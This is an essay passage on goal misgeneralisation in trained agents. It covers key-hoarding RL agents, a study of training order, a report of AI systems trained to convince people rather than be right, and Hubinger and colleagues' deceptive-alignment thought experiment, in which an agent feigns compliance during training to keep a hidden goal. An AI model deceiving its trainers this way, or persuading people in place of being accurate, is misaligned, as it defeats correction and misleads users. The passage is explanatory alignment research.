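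Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave their agents a mixture of levels throughout training, so they did not test whether an agent that already favors keys would stop favoring them. That depends on the order of training, which *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies. It tests agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, to see whether the pipeline predicts the goal an agent pursues there. Developers train current AI systems in several stages, and according to the study, little is known about how the sequence of stages shapes an agent's final behavior.

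### Language models

The evidence on language models is much less direct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still illustrates the problem of wrongly learned goals with the coin agent. It also describes an experiment in which feedback on their answers made AI systems better at convincing people that they were right, but no better at being right. The feedback came from the people whom the systems learned to convince, so the training rewarded persuasion directly, even though the result looks like a means, being believed, replacing an end. The report classes the experiment as a case of giving a system the wrong goal, which can happen even if the system learns exactly what it is rewarded for.

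A closer parallel to the keys would begin with a means that has no reward of its own. For example, developers could reward a model only for working programs, on tasks where running tests nearly always helps. They could then give it tasks where the tests are slow and it can correctly state that they will provide no new information. If it kept running them, it would have neither a mistaken belief nor an outdated estimate, to the extent that its statements are reliable. The researchers would still have to rule out both habit and imitation of programmers who always run the tests.

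### How long the value would last and how much it would matter

The last premise is almost trivially true if nobody trains the agent further, because the agent keeps whatever evaluation its training produced. It becomes a substantial claim if training continues, because every spare key then reduces the agent's reward, and training should gradually correct the behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues describe one way a stored value could survive training. They imagine an agent on a small grid. It wants to reach corner B, but training rewards it for reaching corner A. The agent will run five times, and training can change it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B in the first run, training replaces its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the other three. An agent that understood this would behave perfectly in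 training while still wanting B, so training would do little to change its goal.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" sets three conditions for this behavior, which it calls deceptive alignment. The agent must care about what happens after it has been changed, have some model of what its training selects for, and expect the threat of change to end. An agent that values only the keys in its present maze fails the first condition, so valuing a means is not enough to make an agent protect that value. The example of the two corners is a thought experiment.

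Even a lasting value may be harmless. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* distinguishes slight misalignment, such as caring a little too much about people drinking green tea, from a goal so strong that it could outweigh everything else. An agent that opens every chest but wastes 50 steps on spare keys is closer to slight misalignment. The reward experiments suggest that training would tend to keep such values moderate, since thirst penalties far above 0.04 did not help the animal.

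But a value that is moderate in the training environments can be excessive in others, just as the same penalty would be excessive if the food were much further from the water. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* gives the example of an agent that trained where trees were plentiful and learned to chop them as fast as possible. In new environments, this led to deforestation.
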